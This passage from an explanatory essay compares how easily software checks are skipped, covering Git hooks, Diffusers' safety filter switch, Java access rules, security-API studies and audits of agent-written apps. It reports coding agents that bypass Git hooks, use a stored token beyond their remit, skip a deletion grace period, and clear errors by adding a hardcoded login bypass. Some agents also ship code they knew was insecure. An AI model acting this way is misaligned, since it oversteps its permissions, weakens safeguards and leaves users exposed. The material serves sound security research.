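Git has since made hooks easier to install. From version 2.54, according to the blog post *Git 2.54*, a few lines in a configuration file can apply a hook to every repository on a machine. A company that manages its developers' laptops could use this to give everyone the hook. That would raise the hook to the off-switch step but no higher, because a setting described in Git's configuration manual can disable it for a single repository.

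Skipping the hook leaves almost no evidence. In *Mandatory Use of Git Hooks* (2020), a developer who answers Git questions on Stack Overflow recalls people asking how to tell whether a colleague used `--no-verify`. The developer answers that you can't, and that a team should enforce its policy on the server. A `pre-receive` hook there can inspect each push, and if the hook fails, the server rejects the whole push. Developers cannot disable this hook from their laptops, so for them it belongs at the credential step.

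According to Git's manual, server hooks can be used for access control if users can reach the server only through Git commands. Somebody who can log in to the server and edit its files can also edit the hook to turn off the check.

Moving the check to the server also means that it controls publishing a commit rather than recording one. This is fine for most code quality rules but worse for a hook that looks for passwords, because the password has already left the laptop by the time the server inspects the push.

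### A filter that is on by default

Hugging Face's Diffusers library runs image generators such as Stable Diffusion. A second model checks each generated image for nudity, violence and other unsafe content. Packt's *Turning off the model safety checker* explains that this filter is on by default and that false alarms produce black images. A developer can turn it off by passing `safety_checker=None` when loading the model.

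Version 0.5.1 added the off switch. The post announcing it in *Lesson 9 official topic*, a thread on a machine-learning course's forum, included a plea not to use it in anything public-facing, because that might breach the model's licence. The library also prints a warning, as a user mentions in *Very strict NSFW censor*, but neither the warning nor the licence prevents anyone from using the switch.

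A default-on filter is still far better than a wrapper that developers must find, because it protects people who have never heard of it. But a developer can copy an example containing `safety_checker=None` from a book or forum without really deciding to turn the filter off.

The filter also belongs to particular pipelines, the ready-made classes that load and run a model. In *SDXL Safety Checker*, someone wanted to use the filter with SDXL, another Stable Diffusion model, and learned that the library's SDXL pipeline didn't include it. A developer who didn't notice this could switch to the SDXL class and lose the filter without changing any setting. The filter therefore ranks at the off-switch step within the original pipeline, but at the lower step of importing a different function for the library as a whole.

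Unlike Git, the library can leave a record that its check was skipped. With each image, the pipeline returns a field showing whether the filter found unsafe content. A student in *Lesson 10 official topic* tried two ways of switching the filter off. With the official switch, the field read "None". With the other method, it read "False", which is also the value for an image that passes. A program that stored this field could later separate images the filter had passed from images it had not checked, but only if the developer had used the official switch. The student's images alone would not have shown the difference, because they came out black both times, apparently for an unrelated reason.

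### Private methods in Java

Java programs can call C functions, known as native methods, which can read or write outside the memory they should use. CMU SEI's *JNI00-J. Define wrappers around native methods*, a rule from a secure coding standard, therefore requires developers to make every native method private and call it only through a wrapper in the same class. In the rule's example, the wrapper checks the caller's permission, copies the data, and confirms that the requested range fits inside the copy. Copying the data before checking the range prevents the caller from changing it after the check, the attack that defeated Watson's system call wrappers.

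"Private" means that only code in the same class may use the method, and the compiler rejects an ordinary call from anywhere else. If the company's model client had worked this way, the summary tool would not have compiled. Making the method private is still a convention, since the class's author can declare it "public" and the code will compile. But only that author has to remember the rule, because the compiler then enforces the restriction on everyone else. CMU SEI lists tools that look for violations of the rule but considers automatic detection infeasible in general, and it exempts harmless functions such as a random number generator.

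Java's "private" keyword gives weaker protection than it appears to. Pressler, Buckley and Reinhold (2023), in *JEP draft*, a proposal for the Java platform, describe four kinds of interface that can get around it. One of them, deep reflection, lets a running program access the private parts of other classes. Since Java 9, modules (packages of code with declared boundaries) have shielded their classes from reflection by outside code, unless the application's developer allows it with a start-up option. A library can't grant itself this permission. Pressler and colleagues argue that the application's developer answers to its users, while a library's author doesn't, and that the developer may not know the library is there.

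The start-up options also give an auditor one place to look. If almost every application needed them for some library, though, an auditor would learn very little from finding them.

A caller can also use native code, which can use private fields and methods without any access check. OpenJDK's *JEP 472* (2023) explains that when a module loads native code without approval, Java 24 issues a warning that names the module, then continues. OpenJDK plans to turn the warning into an error in a later release. Until then, a caller willing to write some C can get past "private" and trigger only a warning. A program that can alter files on disk could even replace the class before Java loads it. Pressler and colleagues leave that problem to the operating system, so the language's access rules ultimately depend on who has permission to write to the files.

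The wrapper's permission check has a different problem. It relies on the Security Manager, a part of Java that decided which code could use which resources. Libraries customarily check permissions only if a Security Manager is present. *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024) explains that Java always left it off by default, that very few applications turned it on, and that nobody can turn it on from Java 24 onward. On Java 24 and later, a wrapper written in the customary way still checks the range of the data, but it skips the permission check for every caller, including those who follow the rule.

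The change is hard to miss for anyone who relied on the Security Manager, because Java 24 won't start a program if the launch command includes the option to enable it. But if a developer deletes that option to get the program running again, the wrapper will look as safe as before.

### A server check on one of two endpoints

A check on a company's server seems to belong near the top of the scale, because callers can't edit the server's code. Railway's grace period shows why this can be wrong. Only Railway could change it, yet the Cursor agent skipped it with one documented call and no extra credential. The grace period belonged with the wrapper, at the step where a caller only has to use a different function. (Replicate's *safety checking* describes a milder split for hosted image models, with the filter on for the website and an off switch in the API.)

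Control over the check's code is therefore a poor guide to how hard the check is to skip. It matters more for recording what happened and fixing the gap. Railway could record every deletion, whichever route the request took, and close the gap for all its customers at once. A library's maintainer usually can't do either, because the calls happen on other people's machines.

### Four callers and the same code

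Suppose the company with the chat page had asked one of four callers to build the summary tool: a careful colleague, a hurried contractor, a coding agent or an adversary. The code is the same in each case.

The wiki page is enough for the careful colleague, who reads it and imports `generate`. The contractor never opens the wiki and copies the first example in the client's manual. A warning might help, though probably not on the day of a deadline. A filter that is on by default would stop the contractor, who has no reason to look for the switch unless the filter blocks something harmless during a demonstration. Even then, the contractor would probably not bypass the language's access rules, because doing so takes time and is embarrassing to explain in a code review.

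It is harder to say which of these measures will stop the coding agent. It may read the wiki more thoroughly than the contractor, if somebody has put the page where the agent will see it. But if the filter gets in the way of its task, the agent can easily use an off switch, as agents have done with Git's hooks. It can also write the code to get around a private method in seconds, so the effort that discourages a contractor does little to discourage the agent. Withholding a credential should stop it, but only if the agent can't get the credential some other way. The PocketOS agent, for example, used a token that was stored in a file.

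Nothing below the credential step stops the adversary, for whom a warning is mostly a hint about where to look.

How easily a caller can skip a check can depend on their permissions. In *Safety checker is way too sensitive*, Hugging Face user Krebzonide reports that an image app was blocking harmless pictures, and describes copying the app and disabling the filter in the copy. The owners refused to disable it in the original because the model sometimes produced unsafe images without it. Krebzonide could switch the filter off in the copy but had no permission to edit the original, where the architecture enforced it.

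Whether a check is architectural therefore depends on both the code and who holds which permissions. The code still limits what permissions can achieve. Crane, for instance, could not get a token limited to domain work because Railway's code did not support one. The image app's owners filtered only the images made in their app, so anyone who could run the model elsewhere could generate the same pictures unfiltered.

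### When a convention is good enough

Some checks should be easy to skip. *Mandatory Use of Git Hooks* describes how developers commonly work on a large change. They save half-broken commits, return to an earlier one if an idea fails, and tidy them into a sensible order at the end. A compulsory hook would reject most of those commits, even though they do no harm on the developer's own machine, where mistakes are easy to undo. The server can check the finished work instead.

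Compulsory checks also take time. Suppose a team makes 100 commits a day and a hook takes 30 seconds per commit, so the team spends 50 minutes a day waiting for it. If the hook prevents two formatting mistakes a day that would each take five minutes to fix, it takes five times as much time as it saves. People can run an optional hook only when they expect it to help.

Sometimes a team can only rely on a convention. Herland (2012), in *Is there any way to make hooks part of the repository?*, quotes a message from Hilco Wijbenga, who wanted checks on developers' machines because the team had no access to the server. Wijbenga also preferred to find failures early and to avoid running everyone's work on the server.

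Java's Security Manager is perhaps the best argument against building too much architecture. Over 1,000 methods in Java's libraries had to check permissions for it, and over 1,200 had to raise their own privileges so that ordinary features would still work. The rules were so complicated that, in Mullan and Buckley's experience, most of the few applications that enabled it granted every permission, so it protected them no better than documentation would have.

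So a convention can be the right choice for a small team that knows its own code, when mistakes are easy to reverse. Those conditions can lapse without anyone deciding to change them. The company's filter presumably worked well while one developer was responsible for every call to the model. Then a second developer joined who had missed the original conversation, and a coding agent would lack the same context.

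The need for legitimate exceptions is a weaker argument for relying on convention, because a stricter system can allow them too. Java's start-up options, for example, let an application's developer approve a particular component and leave a record of the approval. However, somebody has to ask for approval and wait, which would be unreasonable for a half-finished commit on a laptop but reasonable for deleting a production database.

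## How often human developers skip the recommended call

Researchers have searched published software for missing protections and watched developers write code under a time limit. Most of this work concerns cryptography, partly because a program can detect many cryptographic mistakes automatically. Little of it directly measures how often developers skip a wrapper like `generate`, and some of the mistakes it counts are bad settings rather than skipped checks. The closest match is the certificate check, which a program should make before it sends anything secret over the internet.

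### Certificate checks that never ran

When a program opens a secure connection, the server presents a certificate, a signed file that names the domain it belongs to. The program must check that the certificate leads back to a trusted authority and that the name on it matches the server the program is trying to reach (hostname verification). If the program skips either check, somebody who controls the Wi-Fi network can pose as a bank's server and read a customer's password. Connections to the real server work without the checks, so nothing prompts the developer to add them.

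Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (2012), looked for this gap in programs other than web browsers. They diverted each program's connections to a fake server offering certificates that the program should refuse, including a genuine one for a different domain, AllYourSSLAreBelongTo.us. Chase's Android banking app accepted a bad certificate, as did Amazon's Java library for managing cloud servers and several PayPal kits that merchants use to send payment details. The researchers picked the products themselves and gave no overall failure rate, so the study doesn't show how common the gap was. It is much more useful on causes, which they traced by reading or decompiling the code.

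In the clearest case of a skipped call, the instant messenger Trillian never called the OpenSSL function that returns the result of the certificate check. By default, OpenSSL completed the connection even if the certificate was bad, and stored the result for the program to retrieve.

Amazon's library inherited its missing hostname check from its dependencies. One of Java's interfaces for secure connections skipped hostname verification if a certain field was empty, which the manual mentioned only in passing. Apache HttpClient 3, a popular library, used this interface without adding its own check, and Amazon's library relied on HttpClient through another library. HttpClient's developers fixed the problem in version 4, but years later some of the software built on HttpClient still shipped with version 3.

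The Rackspace app for iPhones had a setting that controlled the check and an on-screen switch for changing it. The app never displayed the switch, so the setting stayed at zero, which turned the check off, apparently by accident.

In other cases a developer did turn the check off. Developers often test against a server with a certificate they made themselves, which a proper check rejects, and disabling the check is the quickest way to clear the error. Georgiev and colleagues found that developers forget to turn it back on before release, and they suspect this happened at Chase. The bank's app replaced the standard check with code that still contained a call to the real one but returned before reaching it, so the app never examined who had signed the certificate.

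Copied examples spread the same problem. Google's AdMob, an advertising service, gave site owners sample code with the certificate check switched off. Sample code for Apache CXF, a Java library, also had the check switched off until Georgiev and colleagues reported it to the library's developers.

Some programmers disabled the hostname check while trying to turn it on. In curl, a library for transferring data, the option for this check could be set to 0, 1 or 2, and the default, 2, ran the full check. Amazon's PHP programmers set it to `true`, which PHP converted to 1, so curl only checked that the certificate contained some name. PayPal had switched the check off completely in one of its kits, then released an update that made the same mistake as Amazon. Both companies would have been safer leaving the option at its default. Georgiev and colleagues called curl's interface "almost perversely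 bad". Stenberg (2012), in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, a mailing-list message named after their paper, traced this criticism to that one option.

### An unsafe default in thousands of apps

In *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*, Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013) used their tool, CryptoLint, to analyse 11,748 Android apps that used cryptography. They found that 10,327 of them, or 88%, broke at least one of six rules. One rule bans writing encryption keys into the app itself, where anyone who takes the app apart can find them.

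The rule that developers broke most often was the one against using ECB, an encryption mode that encrypts identical blocks of data identically, so an observer can see which parts repeat. Android developers request encryption with a string such as `AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding`, in which only the cipher, `AES`, is required. If they wrote only `AES`, Android set the mode to ECB. This happened in 5,656 apps, about three-quarters of the 7,656 that used ECB. The other 2,000 asked for ECB by name. The documentation explained that developers could choose a mode but not that Android would use ECB if they didn't.

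A developer who chooses a bad encryption mode is in a similar position to one who skips a check, although the encryption does run. The short call works and its output looks properly scrambled, but the protection is missing unless the developer knows to ask for it.

Egele and colleagues also followed a password manager through two years of changes, during which its developer repeatedly tried to improve the encryption. The first version used ECB. A later one switched to a better mode, CBC, but gave it a fixed starting value where it needs a random one. The developer then made the value random, but used Java's ordinary random number generator instead of the secure one.

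Later studies found similar or higher rates. Feichtner's *A Comparative Study of Misapplied Crypto in Android and iOS* cites work that found problems in 82% of the iPhone apps it checked. According to SoS-VO's *Popular Android Apps Are Rife With Cryptographic Vulnerabilities*, Columbia University researchers tested 1,780 popular Android apps with a tool called Crylogger, and every app broke at least one of its 26 rules.

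Breaking a rule doesn't always make an app exploitable. Help Net Security's *Popular Android apps are rife with cryptographic vulnerabilities* reports that the Columbia team reverse-engineered 28 of the apps by hand and found 14 vulnerable to attack. In *To Fix or Not to Fix*, Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) criticize earlier studies, which reported rates of 87% to 96%, for not examining whether their findings were valid or how serious they were. The 88% is therefore the share of apps in which a tool flagged a mistake. The share that an attacker could exploit is probably a good deal lower.

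### Two experiments on documentation and interfaces

Scanning apps doesn't show what developers were reading when they wrote the code. In *How Internet Resources Might Be Helping You Develop Faster but Less Securely*, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) gave 54 people in the US and Germany, mostly students, four Android programming tasks with 20 to 30 minutes for each. The instructions didn't mention security. In one task, the connection failed because the server's certificate carried the wrong name. Participants could fix this safely by writing an exception for that one certificate, or unsafely by accepting any certificate.

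The participants worked in four groups that differed only in where they could look for help. One source was Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions.

| Permitted sources | Working solutions | Secure working solutions | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official Android documentation | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Two books | 37 | 27 | 73% |
| Anything | 29 | 19 | 66% |
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 51% |

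The Stack Overflow and official documentation groups were about the same size, and each produced 18 secure working solutions. The Stack Overflow group also produced 17 insecure ones, while the documentation group produced only three and more often had nothing working at the end. As a result, a much higher percentage of the documentation group's working solutions were secure. The documentation may have kept people from finishing insecure code more than it helped them write secure code.

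Participants who could use any resource tended to read the official documentation first, then paste in code from Stack Overflow as time ran short. Acar and colleagues examined the 41 relevant Stack Overflow discussions that participants had opened. Twenty contained working code, and ten of those contained only insecure code. Someone mentioned the danger in only three of those ten. The 14 professional programmers finished more tasks than the other participants, but their working solutions were no more likely to be secure.

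A second experiment varied the interface. In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, Acar, Backes and colleagues asked Python developers to complete a few encryption tasks with one of five libraries, and analysed the work of 256 developers. Keyczar was one of the libraries with most of the security decisions built in. The odds that a working solution was secure were about 25 times as high with Keyczar as with PyCrypto, the most popular library. But Keyczar was badly documented, and the odds of getting a solution to work were only about a tenth as high as with PyCrypto. Of the 23 Keyczar solutions that worked, 18 were secure.

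Another library, cryptography.io, has two layers: simple "recipes", which make the choices for the developer, and a lower layer named "hazmat", after hazardous materials. Participants did well on tasks the recipes covered and poorly on those that required hazmat. Acar and colleagues suspect that the change of layer explains the difference. If so, even an alarming name doesn't help much when the safe entry point doesn't cover the task.

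These results may overstate how well developers do. Most of the 1,571 people who agreed to take part dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more capable or more patient. Acar and colleagues also told participants that the app's users might work in dangerous places and have their devices confiscated, which would make most people think about security. Even so, in 78 of 396 working solutions, or about 20%, the developer believed the code was secure when it wasn't.

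### Not knowing about a check and deciding against it

Some developers skip a check because they don't know about it, and others because they don't want it. The size of each group is hard to estimate, but most of the evidence points to ignorance or inattention. Participants in the documentation experiment thought aloud as they worked, and in 79% of tasks they never mentioned security. Only four people included "secure" or "security" in a search. When asked afterwards, participants recalled considering security in 60% of tasks, but the question may have prompted that answer.

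Developers can also misunderstand an interface when they are paying attention. *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code* (Brun, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of 129 Python developers on 22 interfaces, which repeated an earlier experiment with 109 developers and 24 Java interfaces. Some of the interfaces had "blindspots", traits that make a security problem easy to overlook. In both languages, developers were significantly worse at working out how those interfaces behaved than the others.

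Other developers acted deliberately. One participant in the documentation experiment said "I know this is a very bad idea" and used the copied code anyway. Georgiev and colleagues quoted a forum user who had "always turned off" curl's check that a trusted authority signed the certificate. They concluded that disabling the certificate check was developers' preferred solution to any problem with these libraries.

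Another forum user they quote wanted a program to accept any certificate because it would only ever contact one server. The user knowingly rejected the check but misunderstood its purpose, which is to confirm that the program has really reached that server. A sentence of explanation in the error message might have changed the user's mind.

The two cases need different remedies. A safe default would have protected most of the 5,656 apps whose developers never named a mode, but it would not stop a developer from turning off the check to clear an error. That developer needs another way to clear it. For testing, Georgiev and colleagues recommend giving the program a temporary list of trusted certificates that includes the test server's, so that the check stays on and nobody has to remember to re-enable it later.

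Removing the decision helps both groups. Acar and colleagues cite work by Finifter, Wagner and Prechelt, who compared two web applications built to the same specification with different frameworks (ready-made foundations for an application). They found that protections a framework applied automatically improved security, while developers readily forgot or neglected the ones they had to apply by hand.

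### Missing authorisation in 2025 and 2026

More recent figures come from databases of known vulnerabilities, which track skipped checks more directly. These databases use the label "missing authorization" when a program never checks whether the caller is allowed to do something, and "incorrect authorization" when the program checks but gets the wrong result.

The *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, which the non-profit MITRE produces each year with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, ranks missing authorization fourth, up from ninth the year before, and incorrect authorization 17th. The list draws on 39,080 vulnerability records. None of the records about missing authorization was in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

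The jump from ninth to fourth may be partly due to a change in method. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), previous lists merged specific weaknesses into about 130 broader ones, whereas the 2025 list kept the labels that the records' publishers had chosen. A weakness can also climb in rank because others became rarer.

GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists 18,957 records that cite missing authorization. One from August 2026 concerns Weblate, a tool for translating software. Weblate checked permissions in most places but not in some of its RSS feeds, which list recent changes, so unauthorised users could read the history of private projects. The number of records is a poor measure of how often developers forget the check, because nobody knows how many places needed one. It also doesn't separate code that people wrote from code that an AI wrote.

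The software security non-profit OWASP ranks broken access control first in *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), which uses data on more than 2.8 million applications, mostly from security companies. It reports that "on average" 3.73% of tested applications had at least one of the category's 40 weaknesses. The category covers more than missing authorisation. For example, it includes tricking a server into sending requests on an attacker's behalf.

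The 3.73% is probably an average over the category's 40 weaknesses rather than the share of applications with at least one of them. A blog post with the same title, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2026), gives the category an average incidence of 3.74% and a maximum of 20.15%. If a single weakness turned up in 20.15% of applications, the share with at least one of the 40 can't be much lower, unless testers looked for the weaknesses in very different sets of applications. Resilient Cyber's *The OWASP Top 10 Gets Modernized* quotes OWASP as stating that 100% of tested applications had some form of broken access control. That figure may have come from the category's maximum test coverage, which the blog post also lists as 100%.

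### Why nobody can average these rates

The studies count different things, so combining their results would produce a meaningless number.

| Source | Sample | What the result counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgiev and colleagues | Products the researchers chose | Named programs with a broken or missing certificate check | No rate |
| Egele and colleagues | 11,748 Android apps that use cryptography | Apps that break at least one of 6 rules | 88% |
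| Crylogger, in SoS-VO | 1,780 popular Android apps | Apps that break at least one of 26 rules | 100% |
| Acar and colleagues, on documentation | 54 participants | Working solutions that were insecure | 33% (40 of 122) |
| Acar and colleagues, on libraries | 256 Python developers | Working solutions wrongly believed secure | 20% (78 of 396) |
| OWASP | Over 2.8 million applications | Probably the average share of applications with each weakness | 3.73% |
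| MITRE | 39,080 vulnerability records | Rank of missing authorization among weaknesses | 4th |

Suppose that 1,000 apps each contain 70 calls to a security library, and that developers get 3% of the calls wrong, with each mistake independent of the others. A researcher who counts calls will find about 2,100 mistakes in 70,000 calls and report 3%. A researcher who counts apps with at least one mistake will report 88% (1 − 0.97^70) for the same code. If each app contained only one call, finding mistakes in 88% of apps would mean that developers got 88% of the calls wrong.

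By itself, the 88% that Egele and colleagues found could describe developers who are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. But they also list the most common encryption settings, which occurred 15,598 times in all. ECB accounts for 8,708 of these occurrences, or 56%, and appears in 65% of apps. At least for ECB, then, the mistake is common per use as well as per app.

The measured failure rate also depends on how many rules a study checks, because an app that passes six may fail one of another 20. It depends on how the study counts shared libraries too. Egele and colleagues found AdMob's advertising library in 36% of their apps, and it encrypted the phone's location with a fixed key. One team had made that mistake, but a tool that scanned the library along with each app would have counted it thousands of times. Repeated flaws within a single application cause a related problem, because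 human testers tend to report such a flaw once, while automated tools report every instance. OWASP therefore counts an application once, however many times a weakness appears in it.

The choice of sample can also hide the omissions that matter here. Egele and colleagues studied apps that used cryptography, so an app that saved passwords as plain text without calling any encryption function wouldn't have been in the sample. The experiments have the opposite bias, since the researchers designed every task to have a secure and an insecure solution. In ordinary work, developers also have to notice when a task has both.

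### Optional guardrails for language models

Developers who build on a language model can often add a moderation or guardrail service, which reports whether a piece of text breaks a policy. No published study appears to measure how many applications use one.

*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes services such as OpenAI's Moderation API and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails as the most prevalent kind of guardrail in commercial use. This comparison leaves out applications that have no guardrails. The same paper cites tests in which moderation by language models caught as few as 43.1% of violations. The share of forbidden requests that a filter stops is *c* × *r*, where *c* is the share that reach the filter and *r* is the share of those that it catches. Researchers have plenty of estimates of *r* but seem to have none of *c* for applications in general.

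The cryptography studies can't show how often developers skip a moderation call. The call adds a delay, and users notice when it blocks something harmless, so developers have reasons to skip it that don't apply to choosing an encryption mode. Some applications, such as a tool that sorts a company's own invoices, also have little need for moderation, so a researcher would first have to decide which applications to count.

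A rough estimate should still be possible. Researchers could search public code for programs that call a model and never call a moderation service, although they would miss private code and any filter that runs on a separate server. A model provider could count the customers who use its model but not its moderation service. That count would wrongly include companies that use another firm's filter or their own.

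Coverage is much easier to establish within a single project. InstructLab, an open-source project from IBM and Red Hat, lets the public contribute examples for training language models. *OneShield* (2025) describes a safety bot that ran its detectors on every new pull request (a contributor's proposed change) in the project's public repository. Anyone could check the bot's coverage by comparing its results with the repository's existing list of pull requests.

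## How often coding agents leave the check out of the code they write

The second developer, whose summary tool sent prompts to the model without the filter, could now be a coding agent. In vibe coding, a person describes an application in plain language, an agent writes nearly all the code, and the person judges the result by trying it out, which rarely reveals a missing check.

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) looked for security flaws in 200 vibe-coded applications that were live on the internet. They read the history of each flaw to work out how it got there.

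### Auditing 200 live applications

Code repositories aren't labeled as vibe-coded, so Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for traces left by two tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps its settings in a folder called `.claude`, and Lovable, a website that builds applications from a chat, adds a tag with its name to the pages it generates. They found 74,800 repositories and kept 38,078 after removing tutorials, undocumented projects, and very small or very large repositories.

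Deng and colleagues then kept only the repositories where an agent had made the first commit, at least 90% of all commits, and at least 90% of the lines. They judged this by the signatures that agents add to commits, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. This method is imperfect because a person may have written part of a signed commit, and some users turn the signatures off. The filter left 9,041 applications, of which 8,695 were web applications. Of those, 984 had a working public site, and they drew their 200 from these at random.

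AI agents did most of the searching for flaws. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot each audited every application twice, using a different set of security instructions each time. The audits produced 11,150 raw reports. Deng and colleagues used AI to help merge duplicates and dropped any flaw that an AI hadn't introduced, which left 2,125 candidates. Another agent traced each candidate through the code, tried a harmless attack on the live site, and kept 1,287. Two of the researchers then examined each one separately and accepted 1,186 as real.

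The human review makes false alarms fairly unlikely, but it couldn't recover flaws that the agents never reported. Claude Code had often written the applications it was auditing, and it may overlook the same flaws in both roles. Two outside security researchers audited 20 of the repositories without seeing the reports and found nothing new. Deng and colleagues conclude that their method's miss rate is below 15%, using the rule that if something never happens in *n* trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. But the trials were repositories, so the limit applies to the share of repositories with an overlooked flaw, and only to flaws that those two researchers could have found. The agents also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice application.

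Of the 200 applications, 182 (91.0%) had at least one vulnerability, and those 182 had a median of six. Deng and colleagues rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities high or critical in severity. The largest category was broken access control, with 339 vulnerabilities in 64% of the applications. More than three-quarters of these were in code that runs on the server.

The 64%, like the 88% for Android apps, is a share of applications, not of checks. Nobody counted how many access checks each application needed. The 339 vulnerabilities average about 1.7 per application, so the agents got about 4% of checks wrong if each application needed 40, or about 17% if each needed ten. One vulnerability may also cover several unguarded routes, because the researchers merged similar reports.

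Deng and colleagues print OWASP's 3.74% for broken access control beside their own 64% and warn readers not to compare the two directly. The warning could have been stronger, because OWASP's figure is probably an average over separate weaknesses. Deng and colleagues ran four AI audits on every application and counted the application if the audits found any flaw in the category. Human-written applications would presumably also score far above 3.74% by that method, though nobody has tried it.

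### Old routes, new routes and quick fixes

Deng and colleagues sorted the vulnerabilities into eight failure modes by how they arose. More than half, 658, came from what they call hidden security rules, which are protections that an application needs but nobody asked for, such as escaping text before putting it on a page. In many of these cases the check probably didn't exist anywhere in the application, so no caller could skip it. In others, there may have been a check that callers could bypass. For example, an application that checks permissions only in the browser has the same gap as Android's service helpers, since anyone can send a request straight to the server. Deng and colleagues give server-side checks as an example of a hidden rule but don't count them separately.

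The closest category is incomplete change propagation, which caused 110 vulnerabilities, or 9.3%. In these cases, the agent put a check on one part of the application but left it off another part that needed it. Sometimes the agent added a check to new code but not to the old routes. Other times the old routes all had the check, and the agent wrote a new route that bypassed it. Deng and colleagues don't say how many of the 110 were of each kind.

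One application offered services such as transcribing speech. Its agent wrote `validateApiKey`, a piece of middleware (a function that a web server runs before the one that handles a request), which rejects any request without a key. The agent attached it to a new router, a group of routes under one address. Simplified, the code looked like this:

```
// new routes: the server checks for a key first
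app.use('/api/v1', validateApiKey, v1Router)

// older routes: the server goes straight to the handler
app.post('/extract-frames-scene', handler)
app.post('/whisper-transcribe', handler)
// ...and nine more
```

The 11 older handlers stayed open to anyone who knew or guessed their addresses. The application fails the graph test, because removing `validateApiKey` cuts off the new router but leaves 11 paths untouched. The function and the line that uses it are both fine. A reviewer who read only that day's changes would have seen an agent adding security, and would have had to open the older part of the file to find the handlers it had left unprotected.

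Deng and colleagues attribute this to memory. An agent reconstructs a project's state from prompts, files and recent messages, and may lose track of a requirement that applies everywhere. That is plausible, but the code doesn't prove it. The agent may have left the old routes unchanged so that existing users without keys could keep using them, or the owner may have asked for keys only on the new routes. Human developers also make this mistake, as Weblate's did with their RSS feeds.

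Another 100 vulnerabilities (8.4%) arose when the agent cleared an application error by weakening or bypassing a security control. In one case, login through Supabase, a hosted database and login service, kept failing, so the agent added a second login route with the username and password written into the code. The error went away, but the application now had an entry point that skipped the real login. Developers who switched off certificate checks to silence a connection error did much the same thing. Deng and colleagues rated 77% of these vulnerabilities as high or critical.

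In two smaller groups of flaws, the check only appeared to exist. One application went live with login code that found the user by email address and logged them in, with only a comment that password verification should be added later. This was one of 50 "forgotten obligations", nine in ten of them high or critical. In another application, an agent tried to encrypt stored secrets with `createCipherGCM`, a function that doesn't exist in the library it was using. The call failed every time, but the surrounding code caught the error and continued without encryption. Deng and colleagues found only 13 flaws based on invented technical facts like this one, probably because most such inventions break the application and somebody notices.

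### Stronger models, better prompts and hardened tools

Deng and colleagues then tested whether a different set-up would have prevented the flaws. They picked 70 vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the flaw, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. Their baseline was GPT-5.6-Terra, OpenAI's mid-range model, with a short prompt like one a non-expert might write. Each of the seven other set-ups changed one thing from the baseline. They ran every set-up three times on each task, for a total of 1,680 runs.

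| Set-up | All 70 tasks: flaw returned | Incomplete change propagation | Side effects of a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54 of 210 (26%) | 4 of 30 | 13 of 27 |
| Weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna | 83 of 210 (40%) | 6 of 30 | 11 of 27 |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol | 55 of 210 (26%) | 6 of 30 | 10 of 27 |
| Agent with added security instructions | 25 of 210 (12%) | 1 of 30 | 7 of 27 |
| Prompt asks for production-ready code | 23 of 210 (11%) | 1 of 30 | 7 of 27 |
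| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 48 of 210 (23%) | 2 of 30 | 9 of 27 |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 50 of 210 (24%) | 3 of 30 | 11 of 27 |
| Detailed technical prompt | 96 of 210 (46%) | 9 of 30 | 15 of 27 |

Every task was one that an agent had already got wrong once, so the 26% does not measure how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary work. It also does not measure how often an agent repeats its own mistake, because Claude Code or Lovable had built the originals and the replays used OpenAI's models.

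Switching from the weakest model to the middle one greatly reduced failures, but switching from the middle one to the strongest made no difference overall. Telling the agent that the code should be ready for production had a larger effect. It more than halved the failures, even though the prompt didn't name any check. So the agents could often write the protection but left it out unless the user hinted that the application was for real use. In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw returned, the agent mentioned the risk in its working notes or messages but still delivered the insecure code, sometimes with a warning in a comment.

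The poor result for the detailed prompt is surprising. Deng and colleagues think that the agents followed the technical instructions literally and used their own judgement less. But none of the prompts was allowed to mention the missing protection, and a real expert writing a detailed prompt might well have mentioned it. The result therefore reflects technical detail without security knowledge.

The figures for individual failure modes rest on few tasks. Failures from incomplete change propagation fell from four to one, but with only ten tasks, that could easily be luck. Fixing an error by removing a protection seems harder to prevent, since the flaw still appeared in about a quarter of runs under the best set-ups. In 22% of the combinations of task and set-up, three identical attempts produced both secure and insecure code, so one secure result is weak evidence that an agent handles a task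 safely.

### Rate limiters that nobody connected

A check can also exist in the code without running on any route. DryRun Security, a company that sells automated code review, reported a case of this in *The Agentic Coding Security Report*, published in March 2026 according to TechIntelPro's *DryRun Security Research* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* (2026) reports that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini each built two applications: one for tracking children's allergies and family contacts, and a racing game with online scores. The prompts contained no security guidance.

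Every codebase defined middleware for rate limiting, which caps how many requests a caller can make and so slows down password guessing. No agent connected the middleware to the application, so no requests were limited. A search for "rate limit" would still have found a sensible-looking function in every codebase.

The game had a similar gap. The agents wrote a working login check for ordinary web requests, but the game also used WebSockets, connections that stay open so the server and player can keep exchanging messages. A WebSocket starts with an "upgrade" request, and no agent attached the login check to the code that handles it, so all three finished games had this flaw.

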